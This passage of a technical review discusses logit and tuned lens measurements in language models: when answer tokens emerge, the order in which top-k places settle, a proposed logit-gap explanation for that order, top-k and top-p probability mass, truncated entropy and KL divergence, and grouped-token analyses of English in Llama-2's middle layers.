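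A second experiment used facts whose answers are one, two or three tokens long, such as "New York City" for the location of the Statue of Liberty. The questions came from MQuAKE, a collection of 9,218 facts, and the main analysis included only those the model answered correctly. For these questions, the model's answer is the true answer, so one curve represents both.

| Token of the answer | First emerges near layer (Pythia-6.9B) | Prompts |
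|---|---|---|
| Only token of a one-token answer | 15 | 1,397 |
| First of three | 27 | 409 |
| Second of three | 20 | 846 |
| Third of three | 12 | 924 |

The later tokens are easier to predict because the earlier ones are already in the input, as with "City" after "New York". But the first token of a longer answer also emerged well after the only token of a one-token answer. Llama 3-8B showed the same order with a smaller gap, at about layer 25 for the first token of a longer answer and layer 20 for a one-token answer. The researchers suggest that the model may have to anticipate the rest of a long name before it can produce the beginning.

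The three averages for three-token answers were computed over 409, 846 and 924 prompts, so they do not all describe the same facts. Some of the difference between layers 27 and 12 could come from which facts were included.

To study wrong answers, the researchers needed to know where each one ended, since a model asked for the capital of the USA might continue with "New York and it is awesome". They had another language model, Gemini 2.5, decide whether the continuation was a factual answer and mark its extent. As with correct answers, later tokens tended to emerge earlier than the first one. But wrong answers of several tokens no longer needed more layers, on average, than wrong answers of one token, so anticipating a long name does not always take extra layers. The researchers hypothesize that recalling a wrong fact takes less effort, but they have not tested this.

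The layer numbers also depend on the lens, since the tuned lens can put the final token in first place at an earlier layer than the logit lens does. A figure such as layer 5 is comparable only with other tuned lens figures. The order of the categories probably depends less on the lens.

### When the top three counts as correct

*Resurfacing Paralinguistic Awareness in Large Audio Language Models* measures how often a model's final top token is among the top three tokens in each layer's logit lens readout (hit at 3). The study played spoken commands to two 28-layer models, Qwen2.5-Omni and Kimi-Audio, and read the state at the last position of each layer. Qwen2.5-Omni's hit rate was 40 per cent in the middle layers and climbed towards 100 per cent from layer 21 onward. Kimi-Audio's rate stayed at zero until layer 19 and rose sharply at layer 21.

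The study gives no top-1 curve, but hit at 1 can never exceed hit at 3. Kimi-Audio's hit at 1 would therefore also be zero before layer 19, so its late start does not depend on the more lenient threshold. Qwen2.5-Omni's top-1 curve would depend on where the final token ranked within the top three in the middle layers. If it was always second or third, the two models would look alike until the late layers under a top-1 criterion, but if it was always first, the choice of threshold made no difference.

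Even a hit at 3 would not show that the middle layers had begun to form a reply to the particular command. Many replies may begin with the same few words, and a layer that ranks those words highly on every input would score well. A control that checks how highly the layer ranks the first tokens of replies to other commands would test this.

The study's practical recommendation depends little on the answer. The researchers read the late rise as a sign that deep layers prepare the next token, so they left those layers out when training the models to respond to a speaker's age, gender and emotion, but they also tested that choice directly. On a scale from −1 to 1 for responding to the speaker's age, Qwen2.5-Omni scored .960 after training on layers 0 to 14 and .745 after training on layers 15 to 27. Kimi-Audio scored .915 and .025.

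## Whether the lower places settle in order after the first

The top token often stops changing several layers before the end, but the remaining layers still rearrange the rest of the list. These changes appear in a top-k readout but not in a top-1 readout. In *Looking Beyond the Top-1*, Lioubashevski, Schlank and colleagues (2024) found that second place tends to settle after first, third after second, and so on. They also proposed that a model fills the places one at a time, as a series of separate tasks. Their data support the order, although the tendency is weaker than it sounds. The case for separate tasks is weaker still, because a simpler explanation accounts for most of the evidence.

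### When a place settles

Every place in the ranking can have its own saturation layer. In a model with N layers, for place k:

s_k = the smallest l for which the token in place k is the same at every layer from l to N

The definition also requires s_k to be at most N − 1, so a place that still changes at the last layer has no saturation layer. For k = 1, s_k is the settling layer of the top-1 readout. A saturation layer is defined for a place, not a token. If a token stays in the top three for many layers but keeps trading places with the other two, none of the three places has settled.

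In the main example from Lioubashevski and colleagues, GPT2-XL, which has 48 layers, predicts the word after "a". "Toy" ranks first from layer 44 onward, "ball" ranks second from layer 45, and "ribbon" ranks third from layer 46. Fourth place settles at layer 47. Fifth place still changes at the last layer, so it has no saturation layer.

The definition allows a lower place to settle before a higher one. In the invented example about the Eiffel Tower, "Paris" is first and "the" is third at both layer 3 and layer 4, so those two places settle at layer 3. Second place changes from "France" to "Lyon" at layer 4, so it settles after third place.

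### How strong the order is

In their main experiment, Lioubashevski and colleagues used the logit lens to read every layer of GPT2-XL on 60,000 tokens from 100 news texts, and followed the top five places. They stopped at five because, in some of their models, lower places too rarely settled before the last layer.

The analysis includes only positions where first place settled within the first 85 per cent of the layers, so that enough layers remained to study. In GPT2-XL that means layer 40 or earlier, which would exclude the paper's own "toy" example. This rule slightly favours the result, because even if the five places settled at unrelated layers, keeping only the cases with an early first place would make first place look earlier, on average, than the other four. But the rule can't explain why third place settles after second.

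At each position they sorted the saturation layers from earliest to latest and averaged the results for each place. The average rose from every place to the next. To measure agreement within a position, they used a strict version of Kendall's tau, a standard measure of how well two orderings match. It looks at every pair of settled places. C counts the pairs in which the lower place settled at a later layer, and D counts all other pairs, including ties:

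τ = (C − D) / (C + D)

The four settled places in the "toy" example form six pairs, all in order, so its τ is 1. The third column below shows the share of pairs in order, (1 + τ)/2.

| Model | Average τ | Pairs in strict order | Inputs with τ above 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL, trained (text) | .187 | 59.4% | 67.4% |
| GPT2-XL, untrained (text) | .082 | 54.1% | 49.5% |
| ViT-L/16 (images) | .149 | 57.5% | 58.9% |
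| Whisper-large (speech) | .210 | 60.5% | 63.8% |

If the saturation layers had no relation to the places, at most half of the pairs would be in order. Every model exceeds that level, and shuffling the layers within each position almost never produced such a high average (p < .001). But even in the trained text model, about 41 per cent of the pairs are ties or reversals. The plain-language summary of *Looking Beyond the Top-1* describes a model "locking in its second-best guess, then third-best", which suggests a much stricter sequence.

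The image and speech results come from 5,000 inputs each. ViT-L/16 sorts images into 1,000 classes, and the researchers applied an adapted lens to the one position from which the model predicts the class. Whisper-large turns speech into text using an encoder, which processes the sound, and a decoder, which writes the words. The researchers examined only the decoder, where the order did not hold past third place. They suspect that the encoder's output, which feeds into every decoder layer, blurs the order.

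In an untrained GPT2-XL with random weights, the order held as far as fourth place but was weaker than in the trained model. Lioubashevski and colleagues conclude that the order is inherent to the transformer architecture. They repeat this claim in the peer-reviewed version, published in the proceedings of the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning.

### The claim of one task per place

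Lioubashevski and colleagues argue that the model settles its ranking one place at a time, contrary to the common view that each layer refines the whole prediction a little. In their account, task 1 is to determine the top-ranked token, task 2 the second-ranked token, and so on. Once a place settles, the model keeps that token fixed and switches abruptly to the next task.

They first tested whether the current task is readable from the residual stream by training logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, to predict the task number from the vector at one layer. The labels came from the saturation layers. In the "toy" example, layers 1 to 44 belong to task 1, layer 45 to task 2, layer 46 to task 3 and layer 47 to task 4, and no layer belongs to task 5. A classifier could do well on these labels just by recognising deep layers, so they balanced the data to give each layer the same weight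 in every class.

In the trained GPT2-XL, the classifier was right 91.4 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent by chance. In the untrained model it was right 86.1 per cent of the time, but chance was 33.3 per cent because only three tasks had enough data. Accuracy was 63.8 per cent for images (chance 20 per cent) and 52.7 per cent for speech (chance 25 per cent). When random vectors replaced the real ones, accuracy fell to about chance in all four cases.

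The vector therefore contains information about how many places have settled, but this doesn't show that the model uses the information to move between tasks. Of two vectors from layer 30, one labelled task 1 and the other task 4, the second probably comes from text that was easier to continue, because three places had already settled by layer 29. The classifier may be separating easy text from hard text. In the untrained model it may be recognising particular input tokens, since the same token tends to produce similar vectors. Neighbouring layers at one position also hold similar vectors, so the scores would be too high if some of these vectors were in the training data and others in the test data.

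The second experiment used two positions in the same text where GPT2-XL's final top token was "artist". That token settled at layer 25 after "wanted" and at layer 40 after "the". Lioubashevski and colleagues took the vector that layer 25 produced at "wanted" and fed it into layer 26 at "the". If the vector carried a signal to switch tasks, the top token at "the" should now settle at layer 26.

They repeated this with 200 pairs of positions from five texts. The two positions in a pair were at most 40 tokens apart, shared a final top token and settled at least ten layers apart. For each pair they injected eleven vectors from the position that settled earlier, one from each layer between five before its saturation layer and five after. Vectors from the saturation layer or later usually made first place settle at the layer of injection, while those from earlier layers almost never did. The image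 and speech models gave similar results.

We should expect this sharp step even if the model has no switch. The injection replaces the entire vector at that position, so the model then continues the computation that followed "wanted", with mostly the same earlier text available to attention. In the original run after "wanted", "artist" stayed in first place from layer 25 onward, so it will probably stay there after the injection too. If the vector comes from layer 22 instead, the changes that followed layer 22 are still to come, and first place settles later. The experiment also measured only when first place settles, not whether the model then started work on second place or whether similar switches exist between the later tasks.

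### A simpler explanation for the order

Lower places may settle later simply because their tokens have closer scores. Each layer shifts the logits a little, and a shift too small to swap the first and second tokens can still swap the fourth and fifth. This argument is original to this report and still needs testing.

To see how quickly the gaps shrink, suppose the logits of the vocabulary behave like independent draws from an exponential distribution with mean θ. Such draws have a convenient property: for all draws above a given level, the amount by which they exceed it again follows an exponential distribution with mean θ. Take the score in place i + 1 as the level. The i scores above it exceed it by i independent amounts, and the smallest of these amounts is the gap below place i. The smallest of i independent exponential amounts has mean θ/i, so:

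expected gap between places i and i + 1 = θ / i

The average gap is θ below first place, θ/2 below second place, and θ/5 below fifth place.

Real logits are not independent exponential draws, but other distributions give similar gaps. If the token in place r has a probability proportional to 1/r, the logit gap below place i is ln((i + 1)/i), which is roughly 1/i. *Adam's Law* (2026), a paper on word frequency in language models, proves a related result for words ranked by frequency. Bounded errors are certain to preserve the order of two words only if the errors add up to less than the gap between them, and this condition fails for neighbouring rare words. With probabilities proportional to 1/r, an error of up to 0.34 in each logit can't swap first and second place, but an error of 0.1 in each can swap fifth and sixth.

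The gaps also suggest when each place should settle. Suppose each layer shifts the difference between two neighbouring scores by a random amount of typical size σ. Over the last n layers, the typical total shift is σ√n. Place i should stop changing once this total is smaller than the gap below it:

σ√n < θ/i, or n < (θ / (iσ))²

If θ is four times σ, first place settles about 16 layers before the end, second place 4, third place about 2, and fourth place 1. In a 48-layer model, these are layers 32, 44, 46 and 47. The places settle in order even though every layer does the same thing to every score.

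The argument also predicts how often the order fails. When two neighbouring tokens swap, both places change at the same layer. First place has only the gap below it, but each lower place has a gap on either side and settles only when the narrower one stops closing. If narrower gaps always settle later and scores are exponentially distributed, second place settles strictly after first in two thirds of cases and ties with it in the rest. Third place settles strictly after second in half of cases, fourth after third in 44 per cent, and fifth after fourth in 42 per cent.

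Averaged over all ten pairs of the top five places, 67 per cent would be in strict order, compared with the 59 per cent measured in the trained GPT2-XL. The two figures are not fully comparable, because the experiment left out places that never settled and because layers come in whole steps, which creates extra ties. Still, closer scores alone could produce at least as much order as Lioubashevski and colleagues found. Closer scores would also make the order weaken further down the list, as it did in Whisper and in the untrained model.

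This explanation is consistent with the untrained model's results. With random weights, the logits are roughly normally distributed, and the gaps between the highest values of a large normal sample shrink in nearly the same way. The explanation is also consistent with the injection results, which follow from replacing the whole vector. The classifier's accuracy is harder to account for. Wider gaps could leave some trace in the vector, but the explanation gives no reason to expect a score as high as 91.4 per cent.

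Some independent evidence suggests that the order of closely matched tokens settles late. *What do your logits know?* (2026) uses the tuned lens to test three vision-language models on yes-or-no questions about images. The leading answer flipped between "yes" and "no" more often when the images were noisier or the object being asked about was less prominent. Less prominent objects also delayed the final answer and left the models less confident in it at the last layer. This test involves only two tokens, so it can't show whether a longer list settles in order.

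### How to tell the two explanations apart

The two explanations predict different orders for positions where the gaps do not shrink down the list. Suppose the first two tokens are almost tied at the last layer, while the third is far below the second and far above the fourth. Third place should usually settle before first if gaps control the order, but it should settle last of the three if the model works through one place at a time. GPT2-XL's 60,000 tokens probably include enough such positions for a test.

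Another test would replace the later layers' updates with random vectors of the same size and measure τ again. If τ stayed about the same, the order would not require an organised sequence of tasks. To test for the switch, a researcher could move the vector in the direction that the classifier associates with task 2 while leaving the logits of the leading tokens unchanged. If the switch is real, the top token should then stop changing. This would be a much better test than injecting an entire vector, because it would change the supposed signal without adding information about the answer.

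Multiple-choice questions already come close to the first test. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* applied the tuned lens to Pythia-6.9B and found that the four answer letters reached the top ranks within the first half of the network, but the letter in first place kept changing after that. On questions about whether a text was positive or negative, "positive" ranked above "negative" on average until the last layer.

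The letters rank far above all other tokens and close to one another, so the gap argument predicts that the set of four will settle before its order does. This counts against the idea that the model finishes first place before it starts on second. It doesn't directly contradict the measured order in which places settle, because all the places involved keep changing while the letters trade positions. *The Hard Decision Layer* reports similar data, grouping the four option tokens by their final place and averaging their ranks at each layer. Those averages could show when the lower options separate, but testing whether the places settle in order would require the saturation layers within each question.

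### Early exit and the second guess

Lioubashevski and colleagues also used their classifier to decide when the model should exit early. The model outputs its top token at the first layer that the classifier assigns to task 2. They compared this rule with two existing ones. One exits when the margin between the top two probabilities is large enough, and the other when the vector has almost stopped changing from layer to layer. The table gives each rule's best accuracy at predicting the next word of 100 news texts. The speed-up is the total number of layers divided by the number used.

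| Exit rule for GPT2-XL | Accuracy | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Margin | 35.9% | 1.126 |
| Change in the vector | 37.5% | 1.003 |
| Task classifier | 40.0% | 1.185 |

A speed-up of 1.185 means that the model skips about 16 per cent of its layers. The speed-up is calculated from the number of layers, not from measured time, because the researchers still ran the later layers to supply the vectors that subsequent positions needed.

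The classifier clearly did better than the margin rule, which suggests that it uses more information than the top token's current lead. But the classifier was trained on examples of when first place settles, while the margin rule used the same threshold at every layer. By the gap argument, the margin needed for a safe exit should shrink as fewer layers remain, so a fairer comparison would give the margin rule a separate threshold for each layer.

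Lioubashevski and colleagues took cases where GPT2-XL's top token was wrong and checked whether its second token was right. The second token was right 31.99 per cent of the time when it had settled at least seven layers before the output, but only 17.14 per cent of the time when second place changed at the last layer. They suggest that second tokens that settle late are less meaningful because the model had only enough layers to work on first place.

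The second token's final probability could also explain the difference. If the model's probabilities p_1 and p_2 for the first two tokens are accurate, the chance that the second is right, given that the first is wrong, is:

p_2 / (1 − p_1)

In the last row of the invented example, this ratio is .08/.20, or 40 per cent, for Lyon. A wide gap below second place makes the ratio larger and second place settle earlier. To find out whether the saturation layer adds information beyond the ratio, we would need to compare cases with the same ratio. Even if it adds none, a second token that has held its place for many layers is a better guess than one that has just reached it.

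### The choice of lens and newer models

Lioubashevski and colleagues used the logit lens rather than the tuned lens. They suggest that the tuned lens, because it is trained to match the final distribution, may predict the final top token better but obscure changes among lower-ranked tokens. They give no comparison of the two lenses.

The concern is reasonable, since a perfect tuned lens would show every place as settled from the first layer. An imperfect one could make the lower places look settled too early or leave them noisy, and only a measurement can show which. Either is possible because the lens's training weights each token by its final probability, so errors on improbable tokens add little to the loss.

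The logit lens could also distort the order, because its errors tend to shrink towards the last layer, where Balogh found that the two lenses agree. As the errors shrink, they stop reordering tokens with widely separated scores before they stop reordering tokens with close scores. The lower places, where scores are closer, would then seem to settle later even if the model had fixed every place at the same layer. Finding the same order with the tuned lens and the Jacobian lens would make this explanation less likely.

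No one appears to have published a replication or criticism of the order using language models from 2025 or 2026. *Dancing Tokens on the Vocabulary Network from LLM Generation* comes closest, proposing that the distribution first concentrates on fewer tokens, then the top token settles, and then the runners-up settle. But its measurements on six newer models cover only the first two steps, and it takes the third from Lioubashevski and colleagues.

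The 85 per cent rule would also be a problem in some newer models. In gpt-oss-20B, the median token settles at about layer 21 of 24, just past the cut-off, so the rule would exclude at least half of the positions. The rest would probably be the easier predictions, and the lower places would have few layers left in which to settle one after another.

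## Probability mass and how much of it a short list covers

Knowing which tokens are in the top places, and from which layer, doesn't tell us how much probability they have. Top-k mass measures this. With p_(i) for the probability of the token in place i at layer l:

M_k(l) = p_(1) + p_(2) + … + p_(k)

Suppose two layers list the same five tokens in the same order, but those tokens have 95 per cent of the probability at one layer and 3 per cent at the other. At the first layer, the list covers almost the whole distribution. At the second, the fifth token has at most 0.6 per cent, because the smallest of five numbers can't exceed their average, and no unlisted token can have more than the fifth. At least 162 unlisted tokens must therefore share the remaining 97 per cent. Some may be almost as probable as the listed tokens, so a small change in the scores could put them on the list.

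Even 3 per cent is far above chance, because any five of GPT-2's 50,257 tokens would total about 0.01 per cent if all tokens were equally probable. However, most of the probability is on tokens other than these five words.

The table gives the top-2 mass in the invented Eiffel Tower example and the number of tokens needed to reach 75 per cent.

| Layer | Top two tokens | Top-2 mass | Tokens needed for 75% |
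|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | the, city | .65 | 3 |
| 2 | the, France | .58 | 4 |
| 3 | Paris, France | .67 | 3 |
| 4 | Paris, Lyon | .88 | 1 |

The top-two mass falls at layer 2, when "France" enters the top two, because "the" loses more probability than second place gains. The mass rises most at layer 4, where the first token stays the same.

Unlike rank, probability mass depends on how sharp the lens makes the distribution. Halving the logits at layer 4 would lower the top-2 mass from .88 to .63.

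### A fixed number of tokens or a fixed share of the probability

A top-k list always has k tokens, so the probability mass it covers varies. A top-p list instead takes tokens from the top of the ranking until their probabilities add up to at least p. The idea comes from nucleus sampling, a common way to generate text by choosing each token at random from the top-p list. The last column of the table gives the length of this list for p = .75. "France" is on the list at layers 1 to 3 but not at layer 4, where "Paris" alone has a probability of at least .75.

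A token is on the top-p list exactly when the tokens ranked above it have a combined probability of less than p. If the top token has a probability of 0.96, the second-ranked token is therefore not on the list for p = 0.95. If the distribution is nearly uniform over 50,257 tokens, the 5,000th-ranked token is on the list even for p = 0.5, because the tokens above it have a combined probability of only about 0.1.

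When the distribution is flat, a top-k list stops at an arbitrary point among tokens of similar probability, and a top-p list can be too long to read. When one token dominates, a top-k list fills up with improbable tokens, while a top-p list may contain only that token. For reading a middle layer, a short top-k list with its total probability mass printed beside it is probably better.

### Predicting whether an answer is correct

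*LLM Microscope* uses several of these measures to predict whether a model has answered a factual question correctly. Its classifier is a random forest, a collection of decision trees that vote. The inputs for each layer are the entropy of the lens's distribution, the rank of the token the model produced, that token's cross-entropy (the negative logarithm of its probability), and whether the token is on the top-p list for p = .5, .9, .95 and .99. The researchers tested the classifier on six models of 3 to 13 billion parameters, using open questions from TriviaQA and multiple-choice questions from MMLU.

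The classifier's score is the probability that it rates a random correct answer above a random wrong one, so guessing scores .5. With logit lens measures, the scores ranged from .75 to .85 on TriviaQA and from .71 to .94 on MMLU. Asking a model how confident it was usually worked less well. Llama 2 13B scored at most .58 on TriviaQA that way, compared with .85 for the classifier. But for Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B, the better of two ways of asking came within .01 of the classifier's score.

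We can't tell from this study how much each measure added, because the researchers did not retrain the classifier with each measure removed in turn. They did report how much the classifier relied on each measure for TriviaQA. Entropy and cross-entropy at the last layer were the most important in all six models, and top-p membership contributed so little that they left it out of their charts.

This is weak evidence against top-p membership. If a model always outputs its most probable token, that token ranks first at the last layer and is on every top-p list there, whether the answer is right or wrong. Rank and top-p membership therefore can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones at that layer, which is where the other two measures did best. The importance score also tends to favour measures with many possible values over yes-or-no ones like top-p membership.

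Middle layers seem to contain useful information. In every model tested, a classifier that used all layers except the last did better than one that used only the last, though it also had many more inputs.

The tuned lens gave almost the same results as the logit lens, with scores of .846 and .847 for Llama 2 13B on TriviaQA. A decision tree only checks whether a number is above or below a threshold. If a lens makes every probability at a layer too high or too low but keeps the questions in the same order, the tree can use a different threshold. The classifier's success therefore doesn't show that the probabilities are accurate.

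### What a truncated list does to entropy

Entropy describes the spread of the whole distribution:

H = −Σ_w p(w) ln p(w)

Storing every probability at every layer takes a lot of space, so some studies compute entropy from a short list. *Dancing Tokens on the Vocabulary Network from LLM Generation* keeps the 256 most probable tokens out of vocabularies of 128,256 to 201,088. It rescales their probabilities to add up to 1 before computing the entropy.

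Rescaling the top 256 probabilities to sum to 1 discards their original total. It also limits the entropy to ln 256, or 5.5 nats, whereas the entropy of the full distribution could reach 12.2 nats in the largest of these vocabularies.

The top-k mass M tells us how much the omitted tokens could matter. In a vocabulary of V tokens, V − k omitted tokens share a probability of 1 − M. Their contribution to the full entropy is largest when they are all equally probable:

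tail contribution ≤ (1 − M) ln( (V − k) / (1 − M) )

There is also a lower limit. No omitted token is more probable than the last listed one, which has at most M/k:

tail contribution ≥ (1 − M) ln( k / M )

With 50,257 tokens, k = 10 and M = .6, the omitted tokens contribute at most .4 × ln(50,247/.4), or about 4.7 nats, to the entropy, and at least about 1.1 nats. The entropy of the rescaled ten-token list can't exceed ln 10, or 2.3 nats, so the omitted tokens could contribute about twice that maximum. If the ten tokens had 99 per cent of the probability, the upper limit on the omitted tokens' contribution would fall to 0.15 nats.

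Truncated entropy can fall while the full entropy rises. Suppose two tokens each have a probability of .5 at one layer. At the next layer they have .09 and .01, and the other 50,255 tokens share the remaining .9 equally. The full entropy rises from 0.7 to 10.1 nats. But the rescaled top-2 probabilities change from .5 and .5 to .9 and .1, so their entropy falls from 0.7 to 0.3 nats.

Rescaling the top-256 probabilities could affect the finding in *Dancing Tokens* that entropy first rises and then falls with depth. An early layer with a few tokens well above a flat background would look concentrated after rescaling, even if the background had most of the probability. The early rise could partly come from this effect, although earlier work had reported a similar profile. The later fall is easier to trust if the listed tokens have nearly all the probability by then. Publishing the top-256 mass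 for each layer would settle the question.

### What it does to KL divergence

The same study computes the KL divergence from each layer to the last, KL(layer ‖ final), which reverses the order used in *interpreting GPT*. It combines the 256 tokens listed at the layer with the 256 listed at the end, gives any token missing from either list a probability of 10⁻⁹ in that list, and then rescales the probabilities in both lists.

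Rescaling can hide a large difference. If both layers list the same 256 tokens in the same proportions, the calculation gives zero, even if those tokens have 3 per cent of the probability at the middle layer and 95 per cent at the last. Treating all other tokens as a single entry shows that the true divergence is at least:

.03 ln(.03/.95) + .97 ln(.97/.05) ≈ 2.8 nats

The floor of 10⁻⁹ can cause the opposite error. Suppose a token has a probability of .1 at the middle layer and 10⁻⁶ at the final layer, too low for the final list. Its true contribution to the divergence is .1 × ln(.1/10⁻⁶), or 1.2 nats, but the floor raises it to 1.8. A floor of 10⁻¹² would raise it to 2.5. The computed divergence therefore depends partly on the choice of floor, which is unrelated to the model.

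### When several tokens share one meaning

So far, each token has counted separately. But a vocabulary often contains several forms of the same word, with and without a capital letter or a leading space. To measure support for the word, we can add up the probabilities of a group G of tokens:

P_l(G) = Σ_(w in G) p_l(w)

Suppose a layer gives "France" a probability of .30 and gives three forms of "Paris" .18, .12 and .08. A top-1 readout shows only "France", although the three forms of "Paris" total .38. The combined probability of n equally probable forms equals that of one token whose logit is ln n higher, so three such forms together can match a token whose logit is about 1.1 above each of theirs.

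Tokens that differ only in case or surrounding whitespace are common. *Dancing Tokens* linked tokens with similar input vectors, and 26 to 42 per cent of the links joined such variants. At the output, how probability is split among them depends on their unembedding vectors, but if those are also similar, the variants will tend to receive similar scores.

A researcher who groups a word with its variants has to choose which variants to include, and those choices could favour a result, even unintentionally. A larger group tends to have more probability whatever its words mean, and the rival word has variants too. A fair comparison groups both words by the same rule and also measures similarly sized groups of unrelated words. Synonyms and translations leave more room for choice than spellings do, because someone has to decide which words mean the same thing.

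Summing a group's probabilities from a short list can also give too low a total, because some of its forms may rank below k. Each missing form is at most as probable as the last listed token, so the error is small if that token is improbable and few forms are missing.

### English words inside Llama-2

The best-known use of grouped mass is *Do Llamas Work in English?* (Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2024), a study of whether Llama-2 models use English as an intermediate step when neither the prompt nor the answer is in English. Meta released these models in 2023, and English made up 89.7 per cent of their training text.

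In one task, the researchers gave the model four French words with their Chinese translations, then a fifth French word to translate, such as "fleur" (flower). In another, the model had to repeat a word, and in a third, it had to fill a gap in a sentence. At every layer, the researchers applied the logit lens to the last position and recorded the probability of the correct word and of its English equivalent.

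They focused on Chinese because many Chinese words are a single token in Llama-2's vocabulary, and chose words whose English translation is also one token. For words with several possible tokenisations, they added up the probabilities of all tokens that could begin the word, with or without a leading space. For "flower", these tokens include "f", "fl" and "flow". They left out French, German and Russian words that share an opening token with their English translation. This gave 139 Chinese, 104 German, 56 French and 115 Russian words for the repetition and gap-filling tasks.

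For translation into Chinese, the 80-layer Llama-2-70B went through three phases:

| Layers | Entropy of the whole distribution | Language with the most probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1–40 | about 9.7 nats | neither |
| 41–70 | 0.7–1.4 nats | English |
| 71–80 | low | Chinese |

The two smaller models showed the same order, as did Mistral-7B, a model from another company. The exception was the task of repeating Chinese words, where the probability of Chinese rose alongside that of English. Wendler and colleagues suggest that the detour through English is weaker when the target language has single-token words. Only 13 per cent of the Russian words in the repetition task were single tokens.

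In the "fleur" example, a top-1 readout also shows "flower" in the middle layers and the Chinese word at the end. Probability mass additionally shows that the shift from English to Chinese is gradual and that the early readouts mean little. A uniform distribution over Llama-2's 32,000 tokens would have an entropy of 10.4 nats. At an entropy of 9.7 nats, the five most probable tokens can together hold at most about 12 per cent of the probability, even if they look sensible on a list.

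Including short opening tokens makes the measure less specific, since "f" could also begin "fish". The number of tokens alone can't explain the English peak, because ten equally probable tokens out of 32,000 would together hold only 0.03 per cent of the probability. Measuring the same tokens on prompts with other answers would show whether the lens gives them high probability for another reason.

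Wendler and colleagues interpret Llama-2's middle layers as representing concepts that lie closer to English words than to Chinese ones. They don't conclude that the model thinks in English, because the lens responds to only part of the residual stream vector. They measured "token energy", which compares how closely that vector aligns with the unembedding vectors to how closely the unembedding vectors align with one another. It stayed near 20 per cent until about layer 70 and then rose to about 30 per cent. Softmax makes the probabilities add up to 1 even if most of the vector has little effect on any logit, so English can have most of the probability in a readout that reflects only a small part of the model's state.

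*Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* (Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut, 2026) applied the same summed first-token measure to three models with increasing multilingual ability: Llama-2-7B, Aya-23-8B and Apertus-8B. The translation task had 16,146 prompts in nine languages, with English as neither source nor target. English kept a relatively high probability in Llama-2, less in Aya and less still in Apertus. The finding for Llama-2 therefore holds up, but the effect is weaker in the more multilingual models.

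They also compared three ways of identifying the language of a middle layer during open-ended text. For the logit lens and the tuned lens, they generated short continuations from the layer and ran a language classifier on them. The logit lens gave the most English. The tuned lens shifted towards the language of the task, which may only reflect its training to match the final output. The third method did not use the vocabulary and instead compared each hidden state with typical states for each language. It also gave less English than the logit lens, especially in the third quarter of the layers.

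Nobody has independent evidence of a model's "internal language" that could show which method is right. Llama-2's logit lens readouts do have an English phase, but these disagreements are a good reason not to treat it as a direct observation of the language the model works in. *Language-Specific Latent Process Hinders Cross-Lingual Performance* (2025) proposes instead that large models work more in separate subspaces for each language than in a shared one.

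Some of Bayazit and colleagues' measures also rescale the language totals to add up to 1. If English has 2 per cent of the probability and French has 1 per cent, rescaling raises English to 67 per cent, although 97 per cent of the original probability belongs to neither language. Their layer-by-layer curves for the translation task avoid this problem by showing the original totals.

### Why middle-layer probabilities are hard to compare

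A probability is well calibrated if it matches how often the prediction is right. For example, tokens given a probability of 0.7 should be correct about 70 per cent of the time. The training objective rewards accurate probabilities at the last layer, but it doesn't include the logit lens distribution at a middle layer.

Training fits the output step to the last layer's vectors, so applying it to a middle layer can make the gaps between logits too wide or too narrow. Multiplying all of a layer's logits by a number chosen on held-out text could correct how concentrated the probabilities are overall, but not the errors that come from differences in coordinates between layers or from leaving out the later layers' updates.

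The curves also differ between models. In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) applied the logit lens to ten models from seven families, using questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. They plotted the probability of the top token, the correct answer and the incorrect answer at each layer, and found no pattern that the models shared.

DoLa compares a model's final probabilities with those of an earlier layer and favours the tokens that have gained the most. It relies on the idea that factual knowledge emerges gradually across layers. In one set of tests, DoLa raised accuracy from 26 to 32 per cent for the original Llama 7B, but made no difference for Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B or OLMo 7B. For Qwen 2 72B, accuracy fell from 44 to 39 per cent.

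Da Silva and colleagues explain the failures by noting that correct and incorrect answers both have low probabilities in early layers and start to rise sharply at the same layer. Comparison with an early layer would then barely help distinguish them. The accuracy results support this explanation better than the curves do, because DoLa uses ratios, which are hard to see on an axis from 0 to 1. Probabilities of .001 and .00001 look identical there, although one is a hundred times the other.

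Both probabilities can also rise simply because the distribution gets sharper. Doubling every logit at layer 3 of the invented example would raise "Paris" from .34 to .45 and "France" from .33 to .43. To find out whether a layer has started to favour the correct answer, we need to compare the gap between the two answers' logits with the typical gap at that layer.

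## What several close candidates at one layer can mean

A few candidates can hold most of the probability at a layer with none clearly ahead. At layer 3 of the invented example, "Paris" and "France" together have .67 of the probability, split almost evenly. This near-tie may mean that the model has not yet selected one of the two words, but it can also come from the text, the vocabulary or the lens.

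### Margin and entropy

The margin is the first token's probability minus the second's. Entropy depends on every token in the vocabulary. The table gives both for the invented example, along with the gap between the first two logits.

| Layer | First two tokens | Margin | Logit gap | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | the, city | .15 | 0.47 | 1.56 |
| 2 | the, France | .02 | 0.07 | 1.63 |
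| 3 | Paris, France | .01 | 0.03 | 1.54 |
| 4 | Paris, Lyon | .72 | 2.30 | .79 |

Layers 1 and 3 have almost the same entropy but very different margins. The probabilities of the top two tokens add up to .65 at layer 1 and .67 at layer 3, and entropy changes little when two fairly probable tokens split such a total differently.

Margin and entropy can disagree much more in a real vocabulary. If two tokens have a probability of .5 each, the margin is 0, but the entropy is only 0.7 nats. If one token has .3 and GPT-2's other 50,256 tokens share the rest equally, the margin is about .3, which suggests a clear leader, but the entropy is 8.2 nats.

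A margin can also be small because both probabilities are tiny. Two tokens with probabilities of .002 and .001 have a margin of only .001, even though one is twice as probable. Their logits are 0.69 apart, a wider gap than at layer 1 of the invented example. The logit gap is therefore a better measure of how close two particular tokens are.

*Entropy-Lens* (Ali, Caso and colleagues, 2025) uses the entropy of logit lens distributions to track the number of candidates, defined as the length of the top-p list for p = .6. In four Llama and Gemma models, the change in entropy from one layer to the next had a rank correlation of .74 to .88 with the change in the number of candidates. By this definition, the four invented layers have 2, 3, 2 and 1 candidates.

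Entropy doesn't depend on which tokens the candidates are. Between layers 1 and 3, the candidates change from "the" and "city" to "Paris" and "France", but the entropy barely changes. Typical entropy also varies between model families. Ali and colleagues found that entropy started high and gradually fell in GPT models, whereas in Llama models it started low, rose and stayed high for many layers, then fell near the end. An entropy that is normal in the middle of one model may therefore be unusual at the same depth in another.

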